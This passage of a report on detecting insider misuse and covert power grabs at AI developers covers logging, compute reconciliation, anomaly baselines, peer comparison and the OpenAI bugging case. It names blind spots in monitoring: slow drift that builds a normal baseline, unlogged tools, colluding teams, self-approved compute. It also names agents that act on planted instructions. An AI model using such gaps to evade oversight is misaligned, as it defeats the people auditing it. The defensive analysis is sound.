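In *When Suspicion Adds Up*, Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) calculated how many times an insider should touch a decoy, a fake file or system that nobody needs for their work, before being flagged. Requiring two or three contacts usually cost less overall than acting on one. When they made attacks more costly relative to false accusations, acting on the first contact cost least in six of nine scenarios. In one example with a two-contact rule, this change raised the share of innocent people flagged under the lowest-cost design from 3% to 58%. However, they assumed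 that one insider in five is malicious, which is 400 times the base rate at the example company with two cases a year. At that company's rate, the same rule would flag far more innocent people for each malicious one it caught.

### Whether a catastrophe justifies very low precision

A covert power grab could do so much damage that almost any number of false alarms is worth accepting, if a few trusted reviewers check them discreetly. With one real case in ten years and a 1% false-positive rate, the example company would investigate about 440 innocent people for each real case it flagged. If each investigation took a reviewer one week, that would be about nine years of one person's work, which is small compared with the harm of someone seizing control of a country.

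The detector serves no purpose if the company follows the cost formula without limit. Suppose that missing a power grab is a million times as bad as investigating an innocent person. Under the formula, the company should then investigate anyone whose probability of guilt is above one in a million. With one case in ten years among 4,000 staff, each employee's probability of guilt in any given year is 1 in 40,000 before the detector has examined anything. The company would therefore have to investigate everyone every year.

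The formula justifies low precision partly because it assumes that an investigation will prevent the harm. A brief check of someone with a plausible cover story may find nothing. Reviewers who have closed hundreds of false alerts in a row may also close the real one, and if they dismiss half of the real cases, recall falls from 90% to 45%. Low precision can therefore cancel the benefit used to justify it.

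The total harm from false alarms can also grow faster than the number of innocent staff flagged. The National Research Council warned that frequent false positives in polygraph screening could lower morale and productivity and drive away people whom security agencies need. It cited a period when the US Central Intelligence Agency had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The council advised against relying on a numerical cost-benefit analysis for polygraph screening, because many of the inputs were uncertain and reasonable people disagreed about how to weigh them. Estimates of the harm from a power grab are at least as uncertain.

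The council advised using a positive result, if at all, only to trigger further investigation and never as the basis for action against an employee. An AI developer can apply the same rule to its alerts. The possible harm can be large enough to justify reading more records on a 0.2% chance of misuse. But before restricting someone's access or accusing them, investigators need evidence that would be hard to explain if the person were innocent.

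## Recording staff queries, agent sessions and compute use

A company can combine a year of evidence about one person only if it knows which records belong to that person. AI developers keep their records in several systems, and many entries are recorded under a program or a team account instead of a person's name.

### Tying each record to a person

Each log entry should record the time, the device, the network address and a login that only one person uses, so that investigators can link the transcript to that person. It should also record the model version, whether the model's usual refusals were in place, and any documents it retrieved, because a harmless-looking question can return a sensitive answer. If twelve testers at the example company share one login, a suspicious prompt could have come from any of them, though the device may narrow the search.

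An agent's log lists the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent at 5 p.m. to tidy up old experiments. The agent starts a dozen other agents, and at 3 a.m. one of them copies a folder of confidential training data. If the log records only the account that all agents share, nobody can tell whose request led to the copying. If the log records only the engineer's name, the engineer appears to have copied the folder. Each entry therefore has to identify the agent that acted, what started it, and the person who made the original request. The company should also keep the instructions that each agent passed to the next.

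Even a complete chain can lead to the wrong person, because agents sometimes follow instructions they find in the emails, web pages and task lists they read. The person who started an agent may not have written the request it carried out.

The computing cluster's scheduling software records training jobs and inference jobs (running a finished model to get answers from it). A useful entry lists who submitted the job, its code, data, starting weights, number of chips and where the results were sent. But many jobs run automatically. If a program retrains a classifier every night under its own account, the person to ask about a run is whoever last changed the program's settings, so the company has to log those changes too. Staff who can load a model directly onto the cluster don't need the company's assistant, and their conversations with that copy may leave a job record but no transcript.

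A company also needs to know that its inference records are genuine. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, reports that the company now signs all its internal token traffic, the text fragments going into and out of its models. A digital signature is a code that stops matching if someone alters the text. Signing has caught one glitch so far, which Anthropic calls extremely rare and benign. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, but neither check can show who was using the model.

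Storage logs show when an account read or copied model weights, which version it accessed and where the data went. Most reads come from servers, which have to load the weights before they can answer queries. These log entries usually name the server's account, so investigators need a job number to trace the read to whoever started the server. Software can use the same number to find jobs that read a model they weren't approved to use.

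The code history shows what changed, who wrote it and who reviewed it. Git, the software most programmers use for this, accepts whatever author name the programmer's computer supplies, so a company that relies on these names should require signed changes. When an agent wrote the code, the entry should link to the transcript in which someone asked for it, because the request may reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single line of code.

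Software can check all the other logs against approvals. A good approval includes the requester, the approver, the exact job or model, the reason and an end date. An approval for "safety experiments" with no end date could cover almost anything. Executives' assistants often enter approvals for them, and an agent could do the same, so the log should record both the person who made the decision and the account that entered it. An approval is weak evidence of legitimacy if the approver works for the requester. Any of these logs is much less reliable if the person under examination can edit it.

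### Reconciling total computing power with approved jobs

Job logs do not include work that someone ran outside the scheduling software. To find it, a company can compare the logs with a separate measure of total use, such as counters on the chips, the electricity meter or a cloud provider's bill.

Suppose the example company has 20,000 AI chips. In a 30-day month they could supply 14.4 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The counters show that the chips were busy for 12.6 million of those chip-hours.

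| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total measured use | 12,600,000 |
| Approved training and experiments | −8,400,000 |
| Serving customers | −2,900,000 |
| Internal assistant and agents | −800,000 |
| **Unexplained at first** | **500,000** |
| Jobs that crashed and restarted | −250,000 |
| Approved jobs filed under the wrong project | −110,000 |
| Hardware tests | −90,000 |
| **Still unexplained** | **50,000** |

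The first comparison leaves 4% of use unexplained. Engineers then trace most of it to crashes, filing mistakes and tests, which leaves 0.4%.

That remainder does not prove wrongdoing, because counters accurate to within 1% could still be off by 126,000 chip-hours, more than twice the amount in question. But it could also include serious misuse. A training job that runs on 64 chips for a day uses 1,536 chip-hours, so 50,000 could include about 32 such jobs, and one might be enough to remove a model's refusals. The method is much better at detecting large projects. An undeclared job that occupied 2,000 chips all month would use 1.44 million chip-hours, more than crashes could plausibly explain.

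The company can learn more by breaking the remainder down by machine and hour. Measurement error is a likely cause if the missing hours are scattered across the cluster, but if they fall on the same 64 chips every night, the company should investigate what is running on those chips.

A remainder of zero would not rule out misuse either. Someone can use an approved job for a different purpose without changing the totals. The company could also miss unapproved jobs if it added up the budgets it approved instead of the hours each job used. If those budgets came to 13 million chip-hours, total use would look low by comparison, because the unused budget of approved jobs would hide the hours used by unapproved ones. An executive who can approve their own project would also leave no remainder.

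### Anthropic's goal of "eyes on everything"

In April 2025 it was unclear whether AI companies kept even basic records of how their staff used the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed what companies had published and worried that internal use was largely unmonitored. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Adler (2025) argued that outsiders should assume a company can't see all the ways its models are being used internally unless it specifically says otherwise. At a minimum, Adler wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyze the logs and follow up on anything concerning. The review relied on public materials, so companies may have been monitoring internal use without disclosing it.

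Companies now review agents' transcripts automatically, but mainly to catch AI systems that misbehave. The research organization GovAI examines this practice in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to analyze them for security threats and for concerning behavior by both human and AI insiders. It calls this moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. One stated reason is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models, for example by building in a secret loyalty.

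The goal was still open when Anthropic updated the roadmap on October 19, 2026. Anthropic announced that day that it had finished another goal early, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, but it has not reported progress on the centralized records in any of the roadmap's updates. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have reached most of its goals, including this one, by then.

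The scope of the records depends on what counts as "critical AI development". Training runs and changes to model weights surely count, but an executive's conversation with a model about how to win over a government might not, since it isn't development work. The people being monitored will also know more about the system than outsiders do, because Anthropic gives all full-time employees the complete roadmap but removes some details from the public version to avoid informing potential attackers.

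### The recording device at OpenAI

The case of the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 suggests that some insider activity takes place where no developer keeps records. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes an FBI agent's affidavit in detail. The affidavit's claims are allegations, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

According to the affidavit, about six weeks before the other events, the engineer asked an internal OpenAI productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met external partners. Then, between September 24 and 30, a chatbot account linked to his wife received prompts about building a continuous audio recorder, and then about a second and a third unit. Investigators linked the account to him partly because it shared identifiers and network addresses with his own. The complaint does not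 charge his wife.

Prosecutors say that on about September 28 he hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could reserve. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it on ten days that month. Staff found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on October 5. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board next to his wallet and identification.

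OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had used its own models to study the recording device and work out who planted it. As Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, the company also said it had evidence that the accused employee planned to place more devices, but no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt the files on the device's memory card, so it is not known whether any conversation was recorded.

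The purpose is also in dispute. Prosecutors say the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defense says the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (Ifeng, 2026), a Chinese-language report.

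On November 24 a judge agreed to release the engineer on a $1 million bond. In a motion quoted in Ifeng's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), his lawyers claimed that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for treating the investigation as finished. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

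If the affidavit is right, OpenAI's logs could have contained the early questions about meeting rooms. But employees ask these questions when they book meetings, so a rule that flagged each one would produce almost only false alarms. The alleged searches for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia would have been stronger evidence, and the visits to that corridor stronger still. A system that combined all three might have produced enough evidence to justify a discreet review of the engineer's activity. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the prompts had alerted it before staff found the device, but had received no answer when the article was published.

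The most revealing prompts were in an account that staff monitoring would not normally cover. It is not publicly known which company's chatbot received them. Even if it was ChatGPT, OpenAI would have held them as a customer's conversations, with nothing obvious to link them to an employee. Software could look for such links by matching staff with accounts that share their devices or home networks, but the company would then be monitoring spouses, children and housemates who never agreed to it. Ordinary records became much more useful once staff had found the recorder, because investigators then knew which room and days to examine.

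### How missing records affect recall

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a company both records and analyzes. A high figure can be misleading if the gaps aren't random. Suppose the example company covers 95% of its sessions, and someone's misuse leaves traces in 50 of them. If the gaps are random, the company will still have 47 or 48 of those sessions, and recall will hardly change. But if all 50 took place in a tool that the company doesn't log, it will have none. If half of the people misusing the models do this, a detector that catches 90% of the cases that are logged and analyzed will catch only 45% overall.

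Gaps in the records tend to occur in new tools, experimental systems and accounts with special permissions, and where a setting has turned off some of the recording, as happened with Anthropic's contractors. Senior technical staff probably use such systems more than most people. A company should therefore measure coverage separately for the people and systems that could do the most harm, since average coverage across all staff could be very high even if the records on a few leaders were nearly empty.

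The company can find some of the gaps by comparing totals, as with computing power. If its servers generated 10 billion tokens in a day and the stored transcripts contain 9.6 billion, 4% of the text is missing, and the company can trace which servers produced it. Numbering log entries in sequence also helps, because a deleted entry leaves a missing number, but neither method can find a conversation on a personal phone.

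Missing records also make the remaining ones misleading. When an employee moves half their work to an unlogged tool, their recorded activity drops, and software may treat the drop as a change in behavior. If the employee used that tool from the start, the software will treat the partial record as their normal activity.

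## Building a baseline of each person's normal activity

Once a company can tie records to people, it can estimate what each person normally does and look for departures from that. This is difficult because innocent people's work also changes, sometimes suddenly, while misuse may grow slowly or already be under way when the records begin.

### From activity records to a risk score

The company first chooses features, which are numbers it can calculate from the logs for each person. An AI developer might count the prompts someone typed, the agents they started and the GPU-hours they used (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models). Ratios can help too, such as the share of someone's jobs that have no matching approval.

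Keeping only the features that look most informative is risky. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues calculated more than 100 features from a company's records, to which testers had added fictional misconduct. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious record above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When they dropped 29 features that varied little from day to day, one detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Those features revealed little individually, but unusual combinations of them were informative.

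Next, the company chooses a time window. Daily totals show a short burst of activity quickly, but they vary with meetings and days off. Weekly totals are steadier but take longer to show a change. The company also decides how much history to use, for example the previous 12 weeks.

It then estimates the normal range, usually from the average m and the standard deviation s, a measure of how far a typical week falls from the average. A new week's value x gets a standard score:

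z = (x − m) / s

A score of 3 means the week was three standard deviations above average. If activity followed a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a score above 3 about one week in 740. Among the example company's 4,000 staff, that is about five people a week for one feature. With 100 unrelated features, about 500 people a week would exceed 3 on at least one of them. Real activity tends to include more extreme weeks than the normal distribution predicts, so the true number could be higher.

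Percentiles are an alternative, and a few extreme weeks distort them much less. Senator and colleagues tried several ways of scaling their features, and ranking each day among the same person's other days worked best.

The company then combines the scores into one risk score, most simply by averaging them, so that a single odd feature doesn't trigger an alert by itself. Some systems also look for patterns in the alerts. In *Insider-threat detection*, Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022) describe a tool they tried out at three multinational companies. It checks for broken policies, then for departures from a person's normal activity, and then for unusual changes in the alerts that person generates. In the last check, one minor alert every week would not stand out, but a sudden run of them would.

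Finally, old scores should fade, because a strange week in January is weak evidence about June. An exponentially weighted average does this. If S is this week's score and R is the running score, then

new R = a × S + (1 − a) × old R

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3, this week's score makes up 30% of the running score now, 21% next week and about 15% the week after. Someone who scores 2 every week never crosses a weekly threshold of 3, but their running score passes 1.5 in the fourth week. The company can set a separate threshold there. It can also use the same formula to update the baseline, so that recent weeks count more than old ones.

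### A launch week and a year of steady growth

Suppose an engineer at the example company has averaged 400 GPU-hours a week, with a standard deviation of 80, and 300 typed prompts, with a standard deviation of 50. The company raises an alert when the average of the two standard scores exceeds 3.

| | GPU-hours | Score | Prompts | Score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 460 | 0.75 | 340 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
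| Launch week | 900 | 6.25 | 520 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

In the launch week, the engineer reruns tests before a product release, so the alert is a false positive. Averaging the two features did not prevent it, because a launch raises both. A reviewer who knows the launch date can close the alert quickly, but if 200 people worked on the launch, their alerts would fill the ten reviewers' day.

The launch also distorts the baseline afterward. Before it, 640 GPU-hours in a week would have given the engineer a score of 3. Including the launch week in the 12-week history raises both the average and the standard deviation, so the engineer can use more than 900 before reaching 3. People whose work is always irregular permanently have a range this wide. A research leader who averages 400 GPU-hours a week with a standard deviation of 240 would have to use 1,120 in one week to reach 3.

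Slow growth causes the opposite problem. Suppose another engineer also starts at 400 GPU-hours, and their use grows by 2% a week for a year. The table assumes that the standard deviation stays at 20% of the average.

| Week | GPU-hours | Score against the previous 12 weeks | Score against the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 507 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 643 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 816 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
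| 52 | 1,120 | 0.7 | 9.0 |

An engineer's use of computing power can grow to 2.8 times its starting level over a year without any week looking abnormal. If the growth is steady, each week is only about 13% above the average of the previous 12, and the baseline rises with it. This gradual change in what counts as normal is called drift. Young, Memory and colleagues warn in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that insiders who take up misconduct gradually can build a baseline that makes it look normal.

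The company can catch this growth by also keeping the original baseline, which would produce an alert in week 24. But most growth is innocent. If everyone's use rose by 2% a week, the original baseline would flag nearly the whole company within six months. Measuring each person's share of total use removes growth common to everyone, and comparing people who do similar work can remove more. An engineer whose share nearly triples would then stand out, though the most likely explanation is still an expanding project.

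### Isolation forests, autoencoders and sequence models

Standard scores treat each feature separately, so they can miss unusual combinations. An engineer may have used 700 GPU-hours in some weeks and typed only 20 prompts in others, but never both in the same week. A week with both could mean someone else is using the account, or just that the engineer started a long job before going on holiday.

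An isolation forest finds rare combinations by splitting the data at random. It picks a feature and a cutoff, divides the records into two groups, and repeats this within each group until every record is alone. Unusual records take fewer splits to separate because they have few neighbors. The forest repeats the whole process many times and averages the number of splits for each record.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training on ordinary activity makes it good at rebuilding ordinary weeks. When it rebuilds a week badly, the week probably contains a combination that was rare in training.

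Sequence models use the order of events, which weekly totals discard. They estimate which action is likely to come next and give unlikely actions a high score. Changing a log setting and copying model weights might each be routine for an administrator, but doing one right after the other might not be.

These methods can find patterns that no analyst thought to specify, but their alerts are usually harder to explain than "GPU-hours were twice the average", and rarity is still weak evidence of misuse. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *DMFI* that isolation forests often mislabel outliers, and that conventional machine learning reduces actions to numbers and loses their meaning. They were proposing a rival method that uses language models, but their objection has some force, because a launch week would look unusual to all three kinds of software.

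Since the methods make different errors, a company can combine them. Young and colleagues had many detectors and no way to know in advance which would work best. Their software combined the top 1% of records from each detector into one list and started with the detector that best matched it. It then added detectors that differed from those already chosen, as long as the match with the list did not get worse, and averaged the scores.

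### Staff who run many agents and change tools every month

Baselines work best when a person's logged activity depends mainly on what that person does. An engineer who goes from running two agents to running 40 may produce 20 times as many log entries the next week while working toward the same purpose. Activity at 3 a.m. is also a poor warning sign when agents run all night.

Replacing the model behind the agents can change the logs too. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma et al., 2025) simulated a technology company with AI agents as employees, using three different models with the same instructions. The simulation averaged 6,627 events with OpenAI's model and 4,522 with Google's. With DeepSeek's model, the working day ended at 10:47 p.m. on average, three hours later than with OpenAI's, apparently because some agents got stuck refining documents. Because the employees were simulated and the models are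 now old, a company can infer little about its own logs from the sizes of these differences. But a company that changed models would likely see some shift of this kind in many people's records on the same day.

If tools change every month, a 12-week baseline mixes records from about three sets of tools, and its average may not describe a person's activity with any of them. Starting a new baseline after each change avoids this but leaves only a few weeks of history, and any misuse during those weeks becomes part of the new baseline.

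A better approach is to keep separate baselines for what people type and what their agents do. The number of instructions an engineer gives will probably change less with a new model than the number of commands the agents run. The company can also run the old and new tools side by side for a week to measure the difference. If the new one produces 40% more events for the same tasks, analysts can divide its counts by 1.4 before comparing them with older records. This correction will be wrong for people who use the tool in unusual ways, likely including the senior researchers who try new systems first.

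### New hires and misconduct that predates the baseline

A new hire has no activity history, and their first weeks are a poor sample of their later work because new staff read widely, ask basic questions and open files they may never need again. A baseline built from those weeks could make later access to unrelated projects look normal.

Companies can begin with the average for people in the same role and shift gradually to the person's own records. If n is the number of weeks worked, one formula is

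baseline = (n × own average + 6 × role average) / (n + 6)

A new employee's baseline can combine their own weekly average with the average for their role, counting the role average as six weeks of data. Suppose a new engineer averages 700 GPU-hours a week over the first three weeks and the role average is 400. The baseline is then 500. After 24 weeks, the engineer's own history makes up 80% of it. The six weeks is a choice, and a larger number makes the baseline change more slowly. This method does not work for someone whose role is unique, and some contractors will leave before they have much history of their own.

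Misconduct is harder to catch if it began before the records did. Senator and colleagues treated all the real activity they collected as legitimate, which they considered valid because malicious insiders were so rare. This assumption is reasonable for estimating what is normal across thousands of people, but if someone is already misusing the system, it makes the misuse part of that person's baseline.

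If an executive has used an unrestricted copy of a model every Friday since before logging began, another Friday session would get an anomaly score near zero, and stopping might trigger an alert. A longer history can't correct this if it contains the same sessions. The company needs a standard that doesn't depend on the person's past, such as a list of approved users. It should also check existing access against that list before building baselines, especially for the people who could do the most harm.

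### PRODIGAL's tests on a real company's records

The strongest public evidence on these methods comes from PRODIGAL, a research system funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A large, unnamed company supplied anonymized records of about 5,500 people's logins, emails, files, printing, web use and other activity. An independent team invented cases of misconduct based on known insider attacks and added them to the records of real employees in suitable roles. The researchers did not know which cases to expect until they had submitted their results.

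In the first of two months of data, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. Reviewers work from the top of a list, however, and the detector's top 50 included only two of that month's 44 user-days with inserted misconduct. A user-day is one person's activity on one day. Reviewers would have had to go through 5,000 user-days to find 37 of the 44. They might not need to find that many, since one good lead can expose the rest of a case.

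Young and colleagues extended the tests to eight months and 27 inserted cases. The combined detector's monthly AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. In two of the cases, three employees worked together to steal files and start a rival company. The added activity was about 0.5% of what those employees did that month, yet out of about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked one of theirs 17th in one case and 13th in the other. However, the researchers could identify the best detector only afterward, and it differed from month to month.

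A surge in file activity over five days exposed both groups. Personal baselines are best at detecting sudden changes like this. Each inserted case also lasted no more than a month, partly because two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less time than that. The tests therefore provide no evidence about misuse that grows over a year, as a covert power grab might.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues report in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that the final tests covered 16 months and 54 inserted cases. They acknowledge that they could not measure the true precision, recall or false-alarm rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were misbehaving. The tests would therefore have counted it as a mistake if a detector had caught a real thief.

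Inserted cases are also only as realistic as the scenarios people write for them. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe relying on fictional narratives to specify the malicious activity in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. Erola and colleagues argue that results could differ significantly with real misconduct. The objection is fair, but real background activity still makes PRODIGAL a much harder test than invented records for a whole company.

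### Why high scores on synthetic data are a poor guide

Most detectors have only had the easier test. Researchers commonly report a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The example company's first detector, which caught 8 of 10 cases among 4,000 staff with a precision of 17%, has an F1 of only 0.28. Its accuracy, the share of all people it classifies correctly, is 99%. A detector that never flagged anyone would have an even higher accuracy, 99.75%, but a recall and F1 of 0.

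The most widely used test data is the CERT dataset, named after a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. It is synthetic: software invented the employees and their records. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer explain how they generated such data to resemble 500 days of logs from a large organization. The simulated employees have friends, personalities and levels of job satisfaction. In one scenario, an employee becomes unhappy after layoffs in their group, starts arriving late and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

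Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they chose most of the settings ad hoc because they had no comparable real data, and that the records were far cleaner than real ones. They write that the data can be used to test whether software finds the employees who use USB drives most, for example, but not whether those employees are more likely to be malicious. If a detector trained on this data links lateness with theft, it may have learned only what the data's designers assumed.

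Yu and colleagues built a harder test, ChimeraLog, from their simulations. AI agents played the staff of three 20-person organizations for a month, and some carried out one of 15 kinds of attack alongside their normal work. Five security experts rated the realism of sample records from 1 to 5. ChimeraLog averaged 4.20, compared with 1.78 for CERT.

Existing detectors did worse on the more realistic data. Yu and colleagues' summary gives an average F1 of 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT. Their detailed results for four detectors average lower, about 0.76 and 0.93, but the gap is nearly the same. *OrgForge-IT* cites 0.894 as the best reported F1 on the same version of CERT, so scores evidently depend a lot on how researchers set up the test.

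Moving a detector to a new organization reduced its performance much more. When Yu and colleagues trained four detectors on CERT and ran them on ChimeraLog, three flagged every record. Their recall was therefore perfect, but their precision was 30%, the share of test records that were attacks.

A real company would have far fewer cases of misuse than these datasets do. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4%. If 30% of cases are real, its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.85. If one case in 2,000 is real, as with two misusers among 4,000 staff, its precision falls to 1% and its F1 to 0.02, even though it distinguishes the two groups equally well. None of these datasets includes training jobs or prompts to an internal assistant, so an AI developer would be using the detectors on untested kinds of activity.

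Vendors' claims about false positives, such as IBM's, need the same scrutiny. Even a precise figure can mislead, because any vendor can raise the alert threshold until false alerts fall by 90%, but the software will then miss more real cases. A buyer should ask how many alerts remain per thousand staff, what share of known cases the software still catches, and whose records the vendor used to measure both.

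## Comparing people with their peers, including founders who have none

A personal baseline shows whether someone's activity has changed, but not whether it was unusual to begin with. A company can find that out by comparing each person with a peer group of people who do similar work. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook from Carnegie Mellon's CERT group, describes a research chemist who accessed more than 15,000 PDF files and 20,000 abstracts in the four months before he left for a competitor. His employer later found that he had downloaded 15 times as much as the next-highest user. The same comparison could have exposed him while he still worked there. But peer comparison requires colleagues with similar jobs, and the people best placed to attempt a covert power grab often have few or none.

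### Choosing the peer group

The simplest peer groups, such as everyone with the same job title or manager, come from human-resources records. These groups are easy to explain, but a company that gives most of its engineers one broad title would be comparing people who train models with people who build websites. Groups can also be based on access rights, so that everyone who can start a large training run is in one group, whatever their department.

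Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes software that ranks each user's 20 closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share, giving small groups more weight. For a chief executive, it might choose assistants who are on the same small mailing lists but do quite different work.

Software can also cluster people whose recorded activity is similar. Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, compared such clusters with human-resources divisions as peer groups, using 27 days of logins by 7,504 staff at a large enterprise. A model that treated everyone alike at all hours flagged 1.10% of the last week's observations. Allowing for the hour and day cut this to 0.70%. Adding peer groups and the login method cut it to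 0.60% with human-resources divisions and 0.57% with the best clusters. The hour and day made much more difference than the choice of peer group. Nobody knew whether the data contained any attacks, so some of the alerts that disappeared could have flagged real ones.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Google has used since 2018. The system identifies a person's peers from meetings, code reviews, shared managers and shared cost centers. One neural network turns those peers into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the people who have previously used a document, data table or internal website. The distance between the two lists is the anomaly score, so opening a document scores low if the person works closely with its usual readers.

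In a test, 15 Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Facade found three or four of them, with a limit of ten investigations a day at a company with more than 100,000 employees. That is a good result for so few investigations, but it missed most of the volunteers. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, and that its way of finding peers doesn't apply to AI agents.

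### Removing alerts that a whole team shares

Peer groups are most useful when something innocent changes many people's work at once. In the launch-week example, an engineer's computing use rose from 400 to 900 GPU-hours, 2.25 times its usual level. Suppose 30 colleagues worked on the same release, and their use averaged 2.1 times its usual level, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The engineer's peer score is then (2.25 − 2.1) / 0.4, or about 0.4, so the software can close the alert without a reviewer. Someone on an unrelated team whose use more than doubled that week would still stand out.

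Facade applies a similar filter to single events. It drops an alert if enough people with similar coworkers did similar things at about the same time. For requests to internal websites and services, the filter cut the lowest false-positive rates by a factor of more than 20, but it made no noticeable difference for documents.

The filter can't help when only one person does the unusual but expected work, such as an accountant's quarter-end job. For these cases, *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a record of known business activity and using it to remove expected alerts. Any such filter can also remove an alert about real misuse during a busy week, so a company should use it for changes in the volume of ordinary work, not for acts such as copying model weights.

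### The largest possible score in a small group

If a group's average and standard deviation include the person being scored, an extreme value raises both, which limits that person's score.

Suppose everyone in a group of n has a value of 0 except one person, who has a value of x. The average is x / n, so that person is x × (n − 1) / n above it. The standard deviation is x / √n. Dividing one by the other gives the score, and x cancels out:

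largest possible score = (n − 1) / √n

Shiffler proved in 1988 that no one in a group of n people can score more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group's mean. This limit is 1.5 for four people and 2.85 for ten, so a threshold of three standard deviations can never trigger an alert in a group of ten or fewer.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, encountered this limit while looking for failing disks in more than 45,000 groups of 14. The disks' scores stopped abruptly at 3.474, which the team that supplied the data attributed to physical constraints. In fact, 3.474 is 13 / √14. Chamness and Traylor extended the formula to k people who are all equally far from the rest:

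largest possible score = √((n − 1)(n − k) / (n × k))

| Group size | One unusual person | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.92 | 2.32 |
| 50 | 6.93 | 4.85 | 3.92 |

A threshold of 3 requires a group of at least 11 people to catch one unusual member, 21 to catch two and 31 to catch three. Even these sizes are enough only if everyone else in the group behaves almost identically.

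Leaving the person out of the calculation removes the limit, but a few colleagues give a poor estimate of what is normal. If activity follows a normal distribution, someone compared with three colleagues would score above 3 by chance about one week in 16, rather than one week in 740 with a large group.

The US standards agency NIST describes another option, Grubbs' test, which adjusts the threshold to the size of the group. If the company accepts a false alert from each innocent team one week in 20, the threshold is 1.46 for a team of four. But if the example company's 4,000 staff all worked in teams of four, the test would produce 50 false alerts a week for every feature the company measured.

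Medians offer a different solution. Ghantasala and colleagues propose the score

(x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of group members from the median. The constant makes the result comparable with a standard score. Suppose nine engineers used between 380 and 440 GPU-hours, and a tenth used 5,000. The tenth engineer's standard score is only 2.85, but the median-based score in this example is about 206. The drawback is that when colleagues are so alike, small differences also matter. If the tenth engineer had used 480 GPU-hours, only 17% above the median, the score would still have been above 3.

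None of these methods works for a founder or sole specialist. In a group of one, the standard score is zero divided by zero. Ghantasala and colleagues add a tiny number to the denominator to prevent such errors, but a person alone in a group would then score 0 every week. This could be worse than an error message, because a reviewer might take it to mean the founder's activity was normal. Two co-founders compared with each other would always score 0.71 and −0.71 unless their activity was identical.

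### Why a group that misbehaves together looks normal

If six of ten people on a confidential project use computing power for something nobody approved, the group's median reflects the misuse, and the four innocent members look unusual. Clustering by activity can make this worse by grouping people who have started the same misconduct. A company can reduce this risk by basing groups on older records or job duties, though neither helps if the whole team is involved.

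Facade's filter is based on the assumption that compromising several insiders is much harder than compromising one. That is reasonable for stolen passwords or a lone employee selling secrets, but a covert power grab may involve a small group whose members already work together. They would have similar coworkers and might use the same files at the same time, and the filter treats that pattern as innocent.

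Collusion is common in fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) found that 49% of 2,402 cases involved two or more people and 31% involved three or more. Some accomplices were vendors or customers, and fraud may differ from a power grab in this respect. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat shared behavior as proof of innocence.

### Constant alerts, an exemption or a baseline that is too wide

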